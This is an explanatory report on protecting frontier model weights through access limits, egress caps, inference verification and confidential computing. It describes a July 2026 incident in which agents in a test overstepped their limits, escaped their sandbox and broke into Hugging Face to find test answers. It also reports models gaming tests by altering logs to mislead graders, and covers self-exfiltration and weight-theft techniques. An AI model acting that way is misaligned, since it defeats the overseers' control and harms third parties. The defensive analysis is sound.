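Whether theft or a backdoor is the greater danger also depends on what the model does. For a chatbot with no access to other systems, it is probably theft. But if a model writes the training code and filters the data for its successor, a backdoor could pass from one generation to the next, and the developer might have no clean model left to check against.

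## Access limits and insiders, human and AI

Signing files and screening data do little against someone who already has authorized access. A researcher with permission to read a checkpoint can copy it without breaking into anything. Software companies limit this risk with access rules based on least privilege, and AI developers have adopted many of them. But these rules were designed for human staff, and AI agents now also hold credentials and run jobs inside AI companies. Developers can't check an agent's references or deter it with the threat of criminal penalties.

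### Zero trust and the second person

Many company networks used to check users only when they connected, and anyone who got in could reach most systems. Under zero trust, being inside the network doesn't make a request trusted. Each system checks who or what is making each request, from which device, and for which file. While least privilege limits what each person can do, zero trust also requires people to keep proving who they are and engineers to design as if an attacker already controls a machine inside the network.

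None of this stops a dishonest employee whose request looks normal. Multi-party authorization deals with that case by requiring a second person to approve any sensitive action. Suppose 200 people can each read the weights alone, and each has a one in a thousand chance of being a spy. The chance that there is at least one spy among them is:

1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 18%

If a theft requires two spies working together, the chance that the company employs two is only about 1.7%. The real chance is probably higher, because one spy may recruit another. A more ordinary failure is that an honest colleague approves a lone spy's request without reading it.

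### One checkpoint for one hour

Suppose a model has started giving worse answers, and a researcher wants to test an earlier checkpoint from the run. The researcher has no standing access to any checkpoint, so they first submit a request that states the checkpoint, the test, the time needed (one hour) and the reason.

People tend to ask for broad permissions because narrow ones are hard to find. OpenAI's *Securing research infrastructure for advanced AI* describes a tool in which a model suggests specific roles that would grant access to the requested resource. People check the suggestion, and some roles also need multi-party approval.

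The system confirms the researcher's identity with a physical security key and checks that the laptop is a company machine with current updates. A colleague who knows the project then reads the request and considers whether the test needs this checkpoint, since a smaller model might be enough. If the colleague approves, the system gives a temporary credential to the job rather than to the researcher. The job loads the weights inside the cluster, runs the test and returns the scores, so the researcher never handles the file.

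After an hour the credential expires and the scheduler stops the job. A log records who requested access, who approved it, the reason and what the job read. The log is stored on a system that neither person can edit. If the request was for one checkpoint and the job read nine, an alarm should go off.

Expiry makes a stolen credential much less useful. Someone who needs the weights for one hour a week has access only 0.6% of the time. But a prepared thief could copy a 2-terabyte model in that hour at about 560 megabytes a second, which a data-centre network can easily handle. The time limit therefore protects the weights only if something else limits how much data can leave.

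### Anthropic's proposal and what followed

In 2023 Anthropic proposed "two-party control" for every system that developers use to build, train, host or deploy frontier models. Nobody would have persistent access to critical systems. Staff would instead ask a coworker for time-limited access and give a business justification. The company compared this to a vault that opens with two keys. It argued that even small labs could afford the controls and suggested that governments could require them of the AI companies they buy from. Anthropic was still putting them in place at the time.

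Developers have since described similar controls, though in little detail. Maginative's *OpenAI Shares Insights on How It's Securing AI Research Infrastructure* reports time-bound access for researchers and multi-party approval for access to unreleased weights. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* adds detailed logs, regular reviews of who may access a model's parameters, and limits on the rate of access. An outsider would learn much more from how many people have access and how often approvers refuse requests, but these descriptions omit both. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* listed a reduction in standing privileges among recent changes, so some had evidently remained until then.

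Anthropic was more open about what its controls would not cover. It first applied its ASL-3 security standard, part of its own scale of safety levels, to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* quotes the underlying policy, which commits the company to robust controls against "basic insider risk" but excludes "sophisticated or state-compromised insiders." The standard therefore did not cover an employee working for a foreign government, the hardest kind of insider for any access rule to deal with.

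### Sensitivity levels and the limits of vetting

Thiergart and colleagues try to cover such insiders in their SL5 standard by giving every job one of five sensitivity levels, based on the job's access to protected models and critical infrastructure.

| Level | Main obligations | Checks |
|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | Standard confidentiality agreement, acknowledgment of monitoring | Background disclosure form, periodic criminal checks, account audits |
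| SenL-3 | Reporting of foreign contacts, limits on second jobs | The same form, closer monitoring |
| SenL-4 | Acceptance of two-person rules, notice of travel | Interviews with the employee and with references |
| SenL-5 | Special rules for custodians, restrictions after leaving | The same interviews, intensive monitoring |

SenL-5 staff are the custodians of the weights. At least one of them must take part in every two-person operation on the weights. Only they may enter the most secure areas without an escort, and they must do so in pairs. A developer can enforce the two-person rule by splitting a cryptographic key so that neither person holds all of it. The company rescreens SenL-1 staff every 18 months and SenL-5 staff every 13.

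The disclosure form is modeled on the one the US government uses for security clearances, but a private employer can do far less with the answers. It can use only records lawfully open to it, which rules out intelligence files. US law also bars most private employers from using lie detectors, requires written consent before they buy a background report, and generally forbids them from rejecting people because of their national origin.

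A developer can't get security clearances for its staff on its own. RAND explains that a clearance requires a sponsoring government agency and a job that needs classified information, and a company's weights aren't classified just because they are valuable. Thiergart and colleagues call private vetting "inherently limited" and suggest that developers may need classified contracts, information from the government or new laws.

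Letting foreign staff use a model may count as an export under US controls. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* argues against barring them and recommends technology control plans, which companies in other industries have used for decades to manage foreign employees' access. A ban would deprive developers of many good researchers and would not address the risk from citizens who need money.

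### Linwei Ding and the spy hunters

Vetting at the time of hiring would probably not have stopped Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in May 2019. He began stealing three years later, while a Chinese start-up was courting him, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, Ding uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to a personal cloud account from about May 2022 to April 2023. The files described Google's AI chips, its network cards and the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer. By early 2023 he was also running his own company in China. In December 2023, less than two weeks before resigning, he downloaded the files to his own computer.

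In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. In August the judge threw out the espionage counts because the evidence did not show that Ding knew or intended that the Chinese government would benefit. The theft counts stood, and Ding received a prison sentence of one year less a day, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). He is appealing (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). In October the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to him (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*).

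The judge found the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, but it went on for about a year. Two-person approval for checkpoints would not have prevented it, because the stolen files were design documents, which engineers need to read all day. Even at 100 kilobytes a page, 2,000 pages come to 200 megabytes, a ten-thousandth of our 2-terabyte model, so a limit on outgoing data would probably miss them. The SenL-3 rules on second jobs and foreign contacts fit the case better, although a thief could lie when disclosing them. Less than a year in prison looks like a weak deterrent compared with what a rival might pay.

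AI developers have started hiring people with experience of catching spies. Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, citing the Financial Times, reports that OpenAI has hired from the CIA and that Anthropic has recruited from US intelligence for "internal risk" roles, which involve watching its own staff. Anthropic warns in its stock-market filing that people apply for its jobs under false identities, and that states and competitors may pressure staff after they join. The hiring suggests that Anthropic now takes seriously the insiders excluded from ASL-3, but it is weak evidence that the company would catch one.

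File permissions also do not stop an insider from recording conversations, and access logs would not show it. Prosecutors accuse a former OpenAI engineer of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room, according to Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Must Stay In Custody In Recording Case*.

### What strict access costs research

Some research requires direct access to the weights. Interpretability researchers need a running copy of a model so they can record and alter its internal activity to study how it produces its answers. Fine-tuning changes the weights. Thiergart and colleagues put both kinds of work inside weight enclaves, which are small, strictly controlled zones containing only the systems that must access the weights directly. They ban interactive coding in these enclaves and require all code to be tested and signed before it runs.

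This would slow interpretability research most. A researcher often runs a few lines of code, looks at the result and decides what to try next. If someone makes 20 small changes in a day and has to wait two hours for approval of each, the waiting adds up to a 40-hour work week.

Approvals also require colleagues' time. If 500 researchers each make two requests a day and each request takes five minutes to review, reviewing would take 83 hours a day, the work of about ten full-time employees. Nearly all of the roughly 250,000 requests in a working year would be honest, so reviewers would probably stop reading carefully long before a dishonest one arrived.

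The best public evidence of the burden comes from OpenAI, which tightened its controls after a serious incident in July 2026, "at the cost of research velocity" (OpenAI, 2026). By mid-August, OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy. A significant number of other workloads were still waiting for more secure environments. Monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covered. These burdens are large, but they mostly reflect an emergency rebuild and new monitoring, so they are of little use for estimating the burden of routine two-person approval. Developers don't seem to have published figures for that.

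Developers can reduce the burden of access limits by matching them to the sensitivity of each action. Researchers can develop their methods on small models whose theft would do little harm, and take only the finished code to the large one. They can also use pre-approved tools, such as one that records activity in a chosen part of the model, without asking permission each time. The tools need limits on their output, because enough internal data might help a thief reconstruct some of the weights.

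Fine-tuning suits this approach. A researcher can submit the data and settings to a service that trains the model and keeps the resulting weights. AI companies already offer customers a similar service. Interpretability research is harder to support this way, because researchers often don't know in advance what they will need to look at.

If reviewers approved a week-long project instead of every run, they would have few enough requests to read each one properly. Engineers also need a way to act without a second person's approval in an emergency, since waiting during an attack could do more harm than acting alone. Someone should review each use of this exception afterwards.

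### AI agents as insiders

An AI agent that writes training code, holds a storage key and starts jobs on the cluster has much the same access as an employee. Thiergart and colleagues describe misaligned or compromised models as "a distinct form of insider threat", because they might sabotage research or copy themselves to outside systems. The first version of the standard has no measures specific to misaligned AI, although many of its defences against states would also help against misaligned models. Anthropic's risk report on Claude Mythos Preview considers both self-exfiltration and a "persistent rogue internal deployment", roughly a model that keeps running inside the company without permission.

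Many of the restraints on human insiders don't work on agents. An agent has no former employers to call and no career to lose. Two agents are also a poor substitute for two people, because copies of one model are likely to make the same mistakes, and a document that deceives one of them may deceive the other.

Developers can monitor and test agents more thoroughly than they can staff. They can record every action, read the agent's written reasoning, and repeat the same situation a thousand times to see how often the agent misbehaves. These tests are useful only if the agent behaves the same way in real work.

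### The July 2026 incident

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that AI agents had broken into part of the company's production systems, acting autonomously from start to finish. The agents reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no sign of tampering with public models and confirmed that its published software was clean. It did not know which model powered the agents.

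Five days later OpenAI announced that the agents ran on its models. It had been testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether a model can exploit software flaws. To measure their full ability, OpenAI had left out safeguards it applies to customers' use. The test environment had no direct internet access, but the agents found unknown flaws in a shared internal service and used it to get online and exchange messages. They then broke into Hugging Face to look for answers to the test. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI says the events did not affect its customers' data or its products. Its later technical report adds to Hugging Face's early account that the agents also copied private source code.

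The agents were trying to pass a test, parts of which may have been impossible, and had no hidden loyalty that a vetting interview could have uncovered. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks mentioned in the agents' messages.

Some agents refused to join in. Another hesitated because the target was a real company, but continued after another agent told it to go ahead, treating that message as authorization. This is a good reason not to count one agent's approval as the second party's approval.

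People also missed warnings. OpenAI says that in late May an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages and using the internet without permission. The leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not realise how important the messages were, and the tests resumed. OpenAI did not connect its own 19 July alert to the Hugging Face intrusion until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced the intrusion.

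Both companies then changed their controls. Hugging Face closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials and tightened the rules on what may run on its clusters. It advises other defenders to keep a capable model on their own machines, because commercial models had refused to help analyse the attack. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research model and restricted researchers' access to it. It now requires high-risk code from models to run in isolated virtual machines behind two independent layers of network controls, and it is isolating, restricting or replacing the shared services those machines can reach. It also requires automated monitors to check the reasoning and actions of its more capable models whenever those models use tools in training or tests.

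OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach at Hugging Face. That is plausible, but easier to show after the investigation than before it. OpenAI also found that the models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software. But instructions don't limit what the models can access. A developer running enormous numbers of agents could still see a few attacks, and one may be enough if the agent responsible can tell the others how it got through.

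Agents also act faster than most approval procedures. Hugging Face's log of the attack contained more than 17,000 events, or about 350 an hour if spread evenly over two days. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors finding a problem, and expects staff to pause the activity if they can't rule out a false alarm within another 30 minutes. A similar group of agents could take several hundred more actions in that hour. OpenAI eventually wants fully automatic shutdown for severe cases, which seems necessary at this speed.

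### Identities, permissions and review for agents

If an agent uses a researcher's login, nobody can tell from the log which of them read a checkpoint. Each agent should therefore have its own identity, linked to one task and to the person who started it. Staff can then cancel the agent's access without locking out the researcher. OpenAI is building tools that can halt tests by type of agent, workload or task.

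An agent's permissions should usually be narrower than those of the person it works for. Suppose a researcher who is allowed to read checkpoints asks an agent to fix a bug in an evaluation script. The agent needs to read the script, run it on a tiny model and propose a change. It doesn't need access to checkpoints or the internet. Its permissions should end with the task, and it should not be able to widen them. Any agent it starts should receive no permissions beyond its own.

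The agents in the July incident began with a service they had permission to use, so engineers have to work out what each service could reach on an agent's behalf, as well as list the agent's direct permissions. Thiergart and colleagues require that any experiments AI models run stay in confined environments with limited privileges, outside the weight enclaves.

OpenAI recommends running its coding agents in a mode where a second model reviews actions that need elevated permissions. The system blocks risky actions or asks the user to confirm them. In preliminary experiments on runs from the incident, the reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run OpenAI tested. Missing a few may not matter much, because blocking one step of an intrusion can stop the rest. But an attacker can write code to mislead the reviewer, so the reviewer shouldn't be the only check on anything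 that involves the weights.

AI-written code is hard to review mainly because there may be so much of it. If agents write 100,000 lines a day and a careful person can review 300 lines an hour, reading everything would take more than 40 full-time reviewers. Developers will probably have to reserve human review for the code that could do the most damage, such as code that loads weights or changes permissions, network boundaries or logging. Two people should approve this code, and the agent that wrote it should not be able to deploy it itself. Automated tests and a reviewing model are probably enough for a script that draws graphs inside a sandbox.

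The logs need protection from the agents too. OpenAI found that its models had sometimes tried to erase or alter records of their work to mislead the automated graders. None of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors use, presumably because the agents could not write to them.

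## Limiting how much data can leave

An egress limit caps how much data can leave a site's network. A credential that expires after an hour is little protection if the network can send out a 2-terabyte model in that hour. If the site's connection to the outside world can send only 20 gigabytes a day, a thief would get about 0.8 gigabytes in an hour, or 0.04% of the model.

Unlike most defences in this field, limiting outbound data depends on a peculiarity of AI, which is that model weights are huge while the text customers receive is small. At about 2 bytes per token, a 1,000-token answer takes up 2 kilobytes, so 20 gigabytes is enough for 10 million answers a day. A hospital can't protect its records this way, because one stolen record may be no larger than an ordinary email.

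### From a blog post to a physical cap

Ryan Greenblatt set out the idea in detail in February 2024, in Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*. If a developer sends out less data over a model's whole life than the weights contain, even an intruder with full control of the servers cannot send out a complete copy, however long the intrusion lasts.

The argument starts from a rule of thumb that developers get the most capable model for their money by training on about 20 tokens per weight. If they expected the model to generate vastly more text than that, they would do better to spend more on training it. Lifetime output should therefore be at most 10 to 100 times the training data, and perhaps much less. Compression can shrink it further. As an illustration, Greenblatt imagined a 100-terabyte model writing a 100,000-token book for each of 8 billion people:

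8 × 10¹⁴ tokens × 0.1 bits per token = 8 × 10¹³ bits = 10 terabytes

That is a tenth of the model's size, but it assumes an optimistic 0.1 bits per token. In a test on small models, compression got below 1 bit per token, but 0.1 looked unlikely without further measures. At 1 bit, the books would take up as much space as the model. Greenblatt gave about a 25% chance that upload limits could cheaply stop every theft short of a physical one, and about a 60% chance that they would at least be a useful extra defence.

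Traffic now seems too heavy for an egress limit to prevent theft outright. Rinberg (2026), in *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, roughly estimates that OpenAI sends out 1 terabyte of text a day and that a leading model is also about 1 terabyte. A reader's comment on the post suggests 1 to 10 terabytes for both the model and the daily output of a single data centre. The cap can't be lower than what customers need, so if these figures are roughly right, it must let out a model's worth of data every day or so. An egress limit can then only slow a theft enough for someone to notice and stop it.

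RAND's 2024 study included hardware limits on outgoing data at SL4. In May 2025, Anthropic announced that it had put "preliminary" egress controls into use, which restrict the flow of data out of the environments that hold the weights. Security systems can block traffic when an unusual volume suggests a theft. The announcement gives no figure for the limit, and the company expected to reach low enough limits only "over time". The controls had an immediate benefit because engineers had to find out where data was leaving. In its full report, Anthropic called the control experimental and described it as a step towards isolated networks, in case the weights eventually need them.

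The SL5 standard, by Thiergart and colleagues, goes further by requiring hardware to enforce the cap around each weight enclave, so that it holds even if every other defence fails. Developers can use less of the cap by keeping bulky material, such as a model's written reasoning, inside the enclave. The standard doesn't set a number for the cap. Its main stated assumption is that the model is much larger than the outputs that have to leave, which is a safer assumption for an SL5 network, which has no public-facing systems, than for a popular chatbot.

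A cap is also a good example of economy of mechanism, since the device that enforces it only has to count bits. Rinberg thinks this should take fewer than 200 lines of code, or just a wire with low enough bandwidth. Greenblatt suggests splitting the signal in the fibre-optic cable and counting the bits with several devices from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one device isn't enough to defeat the cap.

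### How long a theft takes

Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, offer a simple model of a theft over the network:

days needed = model size × fraction remaining after compression ÷ data moved per day

chance of success = (1 − p)^(days needed)

Here p is the chance that the defender detects the theft on any given day. The paper's "compression ratio" is the fraction of the file's size that remains after compression, so a ratio of 1/16 means the file shrinks to a sixteenth of its original size.

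Suppose an intruder can move 20 gigabytes a day and has a 1% chance of being caught each day. Compressing our 2-terabyte model from 16 bits per weight to 1 would shrink it to 125 gigabytes.

| | Days needed | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed | 2,000 ÷ 20 = 100 | 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37% |
| 1 bit per weight | 125 ÷ 20 = 6.25 | 0.99^6.25 ≈ 94% |

To bring the intruder's chance of success back down to 37%, the defender would have to cut the transfer rate to 1.25 gigabytes a day or raise the daily chance of detection to about 15%.

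The model's weakest assumption is that p is fixed. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that an intruder who moves more data each day may be easier to detect. If the daily chance of detection rises in proportion to the data moved, then at 40 gigabytes a day it is 2%, the uncompressed theft takes 50 days, and the intruder succeeds about 36% of the time. Speed then hardly matters, and the chance of success depends almost entirely on the size of the file, so compression helps the intruder even more.

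In practice, alarms often trigger only above a threshold. An intruder who stays below it may face almost no risk of detection on any given day, and in that case the developer is protected only by the time the theft takes. A model that takes two years to steal may be worth little by the time the thief has all of it.

### How small can a stolen model get?

Developers sometimes compress a model to as little as 4 bits per weight for serving, and the compressed model has to run fast. A thief, by contrast, can accept a file that needs a lot of repair before it works. Brown and colleagues compressed a model by replacing small groups of weights with references to a shared list of typical groups, then unpacked it and trained it further to repair the damage.

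They tested this on two small open models, using a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which random guessing scores about 25%.

| Model | Original | Light compression | Medium | Heavy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 56.5% | 55.5% (2.03 bits) | 54.9% (1.15 bits) | 48.4% (0.58 bits) |
| Qwen2-7B | 70.5% | 65.5% (3.01 bits) | 61.2% (2.26 bits) | 48.5% (1.5 bits) |

Repairing the smaller model, which has 1.5 billion weights, took 1 billion tokens, a tiny fraction of the 7 trillion used to train it. At 1.15 bits per weight, it lost only 1.6 percentage points on the test. But the test missed some of the damage, because the compressed model was clearly worse at predicting ordinary web text. The larger model lost 22 points at 1.5 bits per weight, but it got only a twentieth as much repair training, so the results don't show whether larger models are harder to compress or just need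 more repair.

The paper nevertheless suggests that larger models may be easier to compress. Its most alarming figure is for Llama-3-70B, whose 70 billion weights might shrink to 0.1 bits each. At that rate, our model would take up 12.5 gigabytes, which an intruder could move out in 15 hours. But the researchers measured only how far the compressed weights were from the originals, not whether the unpacked model still worked. The 1 bit per weight used in the calculation above is more plausible, though it too extrapolates from a model more than 600 times smaller than ours.

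### Changing the weights to make theft harder

A developer could try to make the weights harder to compress. Brown and colleagues fine-tuned a small model so that its weights resembled each other less, but this made compression only 3–10% more costly.

They had more success with watermarks, which may help to trace a theft but don't prevent it. A watermark is a pattern of tiny changes to the weights that the developer can later recognise. Theirs stored 128 bits, enough to record where and when a server held that copy. Adding it took a tenth of a second on one accelerator, and the researchers could still read it perfectly after brief fine-tuning. If a stolen model turned up, the developer could identify the data centre it came from and look for the weakness there.

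The researchers did not test whether a thief could remove the watermark on purpose. A thief might also remove it by accident, since compressing a model to 1 bit per weight discards most of the fine detail that can hold a watermark. The developer also needs a copy of the stolen weights to read the watermark, which it won't get from a government that runs the model in secret. Watermarks also complicate signing, because every marked copy has a different hash and needs its own release approval.

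### Checking that the model wrote the answer

An intruder who controls the servers might hide pieces of the weights in the answers that customers receive. *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration* (Karvonen, 2024) proposes flagging text to which a language model assigns low probability. This should catch crude attempts, but text can read naturally and still carry hidden data. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) therefore checks whether the model would have produced the answer.

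A language model chooses each token partly at random, using random numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. If the system records the seed, a separate verification server can repeat the calculation and check whether it gets the same tokens. The rounding differences that make training runs hard to repeat also affect this check, but in these experiments they left only about 2% of tokens in doubt. An intruder has some freedom to choose between plausible tokens at those points, but a changed token almost anywhere else looks suspicious.

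Checking an answer takes much less compute than generating it, because the verification server can process the finished answer in one pass instead of token by token. It also needs to check only a random sample. The server needs its own copy of the weights, which attackers could steal, but it sends out little more than alerts, so its egress limit can be very strict.

Rinberg and colleagues tested the method on four open models with 3 billion to 30 billion weights. For the largest, they calculated that less than 0.5% of the information in the answers could be hidden data without being detected, which would slow a thief down by a factor of more than 200. If a model's weights take up 1 terabyte and it sends out 1 terabyte of text a day, the minimum time to steal them rises from about one day to more than 200.

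The limit applies to any hiding scheme that passes the check, but the researchers measured it on 500 prompts from ordinary users, and an intruder could look for prompts that leave more tokens in doubt. The paper also gives two different false alarm rates, below 1% in the abstract and 0.01% in the list of results. A developer checking a billion tokens a day would get up to 10 million false flags at the first rate and about 100,000 at the second.

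The guarantee also requires that the verification server be uncompromised, that the intruder be unable to alter the logs or predict which answers the server will check, and that no data leave by another route, such as the timing of messages. The check can stop an answer from leaving only if the developer holds answers back until they pass.

Compression weakens this defence too. If an intruder can hide 5 gigabytes (0.5% of a terabyte) in each day's answers, stealing our uncompressed model takes 400 days. At 1 bit per weight, it takes 25 days. That is still long enough for a security team to investigate an alarm, but if the chance of detection is 1% a day, the intruder would succeed 78% of the time.

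### Compressing the legitimate traffic

Compressing customers' text could let the developer lower the cap without refusing any requests. Greenblatt's original proposal relied on this, with the same small model on both sides of the boundary. The small model predicts each token of the large model's answer. The more probable the actual token was under that prediction, the fewer bits the system needs to send. The copy outside the boundary uses those bits to reconstruct the answer.

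Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, tested how far this can go. A general-purpose small model reduced chatbot answers to 18% of their size, and small models adapted to particular topics reduced them to 9%. Asking the large model to rewrite its answer as briefly as possible brought this down to about 3% on maths and coding problems, although the customer then gets a different text. In the case of a 1-terabyte model and 1 terabyte of daily text, Rinberg estimates that the minimum theft time rises from one day to 5, 10 and 20 days respectively. (A ratio of 3% would actually give 33.)

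A more extreme method works like the game Twenty Questions. The small model drafts an answer and generates ten yes-or-no questions about it. The large model's replies take up only ten bits, and the small model uses them to revise its draft. This solved 23–72% of the problems that the large model could do and the small one could not on easier tests, and 7–38% on harder ones.

These numbers overstate how well the method works, because the large model had access to the correct answer when it replied. On the easier tests, the small model also did about as well when it answered its own questions. Rinberg's estimate of 250 days for this method assumes that it always works, and the post says it isn't ready for use.

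Even the simpler methods need both copies of the small model to make identical predictions, and a rounding difference can garble the rest of an answer. A more basic limitation is that thieves can compress data too. Without compression, our 2-terabyte model could leave in two days through a 1-terabyte daily cap. If the developer compresses its text to a tenth of its size and lowers the cap to 100 gigabytes, but the thief compresses the weights to 125 gigabytes, the theft takes 1.25 days. That is less than the original two days, but under the old cap the compressed weights could leave in three hours.

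These are worst cases, in which the thief uses the whole connection. Customers would get no answers, and somebody would surely notice within minutes. A thief who wants to avoid notice can use only the spare capacity that the developer leaves for busy periods, plus whatever data they can hide inside real answers. The developer can reduce the spare capacity by allowing short bursts of traffic while capping the daily total.

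### Video, many sites and portable drives

Video is a hard case because it makes legitimate traffic enormous. Brown and colleagues imagine a thief who controls 200,000 customer accounts, or 0.2% of a service's daily users, and can use a tenth of the data those accounts receive. Their figures for a model with 1.8 trillion weights give these theft times:

| Each user receives per day | Stolen per day | Full model | Compressed to 1/32 |
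|---|---|---|---|
| 10 pages of text | 0.6 GB | 6,000 days | 188 days |
| The same, plus one image | 31 GB | 118 days | 3.7 days |
| The same, plus 30 minutes of voice | 607 GB | 5.9 days | 4.5 hours |
| The same, plus 30 minutes of video | 23 TB | 3.7 hours | 7 minutes |

The inputs are rough guesses, but modest errors in them hardly matter because the data stolen per day rises almost 40,000-fold from the first row to the last. A cap on total traffic gives almost no protection to a service that sends everyone half an hour of video.

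The paper proposes putting the language model on separate servers that send only text to the machines that produce the video. The strict limit can then apply to the connection between them. This protects the language model but not the video model, whose weights remain behind the high-bandwidth connection. The approach also doesn't work if a single model produces both text and video.

Hosting a model at many sites is a problem even if the service sends only text. If ten data centres hold the same model and each can send out 20 gigabytes a day, an intruder in all ten can take a different tenth from each. The theft then takes 10 days instead of 100, or 15 hours if the weights are compressed to 1 bit each. The developer therefore has to set one budget for all the sites together. Capping each server separately would be much worse, because 10,000 servers sending 20 gigabytes a day each could leak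 the whole model in under 15 minutes.

One countermeasure is to rearrange the weights regularly in ways that don't affect the model's answers, so that pieces stolen at different times or places don't fit together. Brown and colleagues found a way to realign one layer of a small model and make it useful again using few resources. Rebuilding the whole model from realigned pieces was much harder, so rearranging the weights may still delay a thief somewhat.

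An egress limit also slows the developer's own transfers. At 20 gigabytes a day, a training site would need 100 days to send the finished 2-terabyte model to the data centre that serves customers. Thiergart and colleagues require encrypted physical media for transfers above the limit, which would make it hard to train one model across several sites.

A cap does very little to protect small secrets, such as the design documents Linwei Ding took from Google. Some companies adapt a public model with a private add-on of perhaps 100 megabytes, which an intruder could copy out in 2.4 hours at 1 gigabyte a day. A cap also can't stop an intruder from using the model where it is, or a rival from training another model on its answers.

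A cap on network traffic can't stop physical theft, so Greenblatt's design also includes a single entrance, searches of everyone who leaves, and staff who work in groups of five and watch each other. But with a stricter cap, the developer has to carry its own models out through that entrance more often. A courier with an encrypted drive is an obvious target, so the developer must make sure that the key never travels with the drive.

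## Hardware that protects weights in use

Encryption protects the weights on a stolen drive as long as the thief doesn't have the key. But methods for computing on encrypted data are far too slow for a large model, so the weights have to be decrypted before an accelerator can use them. On an ordinary server, anyone who controls the operating system can then read them from memory. So can anyone who controls the hypervisor, the program that divides one machine into several virtual ones. In a rented data centre, that includes the company that runs it.

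Confidential computing is meant to protect data in use by processing it inside hardware that keeps it encrypted or isolated from the machine's operator and operating system.

### The parts of a protected machine

A root of trust is a small hardware component that holds cryptographic keys and that nobody can change after manufacture. When a machine with secure boot starts, the root of trust checks the signature on the firmware before running it. The firmware then checks the next program, and so on up to the operating system.

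A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an area that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine. The processor encrypts the area's memory with keys that the operating system and hypervisor never receive. Remote attestation lets another computer check what software is running there. The hardware hashes the software as it loads and signs the hashes, and the other computer compares them with the expected values.

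### Releasing one key

*Hardware-Enabled Security*, a NIST draft (Bartock, Souppaya and Knoll, 2026), describes a working example in which a rented Intel server decrypts an AI model and runs it on sample health data. A developer could protect our 2-terabyte model in much the same way, by encrypting the weights and keeping the key on a separate key server.

When the machine starts, its hardware hashes the firmware, the operating system and the application that will run the model. The application creates a new key pair, puts the public key in the attestation report and keeps the private key in protected memory. The processor then signs the report with its attestation key, which the manufacturer has certified.

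A verification service checks the signature on the attestation report and returns a token, which the application sends to the key server. The key server compares the measurements with its approved values, which might require a particular version of the application, up-to-date firmware and verified hardware. In the NIST example, the system that stores the keys then applies a second, independent policy. If both policies allow the key's release, the key server encrypts the model's key with the application's public key and sends it back. Only the application can decrypt this reply, so a thief who copies the token can't use it to get the key. The application then uses the key to decrypt the weights in protected memory. A server with accelerators also needs a report from each accelerator.

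Attestation shows which software is running, but not whether it is safe. If the approved application has a flaw that lets an attacker read its memory, the key server will still release the key to it. Updates also take more work. A new driver changes the measurement, so the key server will refuse every updated machine until someone adds the new value to the approved list. Someone also has to remove the old value, or an intruder could start the old, vulnerable version and receive the key. Anyone who can edit the list can in effect hand out the weights, so changing it should require two people.

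### The cost in speed

NVIDIA offers a confidential mode on its H100 and newer Blackwell accelerators. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compares the same jobs with protection on and off on a server with eight Blackwell B200s. Their company, Confidential.ai, presumably benefits from low overhead figures, but they also report unfavorable ones. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) tests a single H100.

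| Job | Hardware | Cost of protection |
|---|---|---|
| Serving, well-tuned software | One to eight B200s | Under 1% to about 3% |
| Serving, standard software | One B200 | 35–39% |
| Serving | One H100 | Unprotected mode handled about 11–21% more |
| Training with 16-bit numbers | Eight B200s | 10–13% |
| Training with 8-bit numbers | Eight B200s | 24% |

Arithmetic inside the accelerator runs at almost full speed, but encrypting what goes in and out causes delays. Encryption adds about 12 microseconds to each command the processor sends to the accelerator. In a stripped-down test by Asad and Grunseid, each step of text generation involved about 181 such commands and took 2.4 times as long with protection. When the software bundled all the tasks into a single command, protection added 4% to the time for each step.

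Wang and colleagues suggest reserving 15–25% more capacity for a protected H100 service. They measured speed with secure boot, one of the basic protections, switched off.

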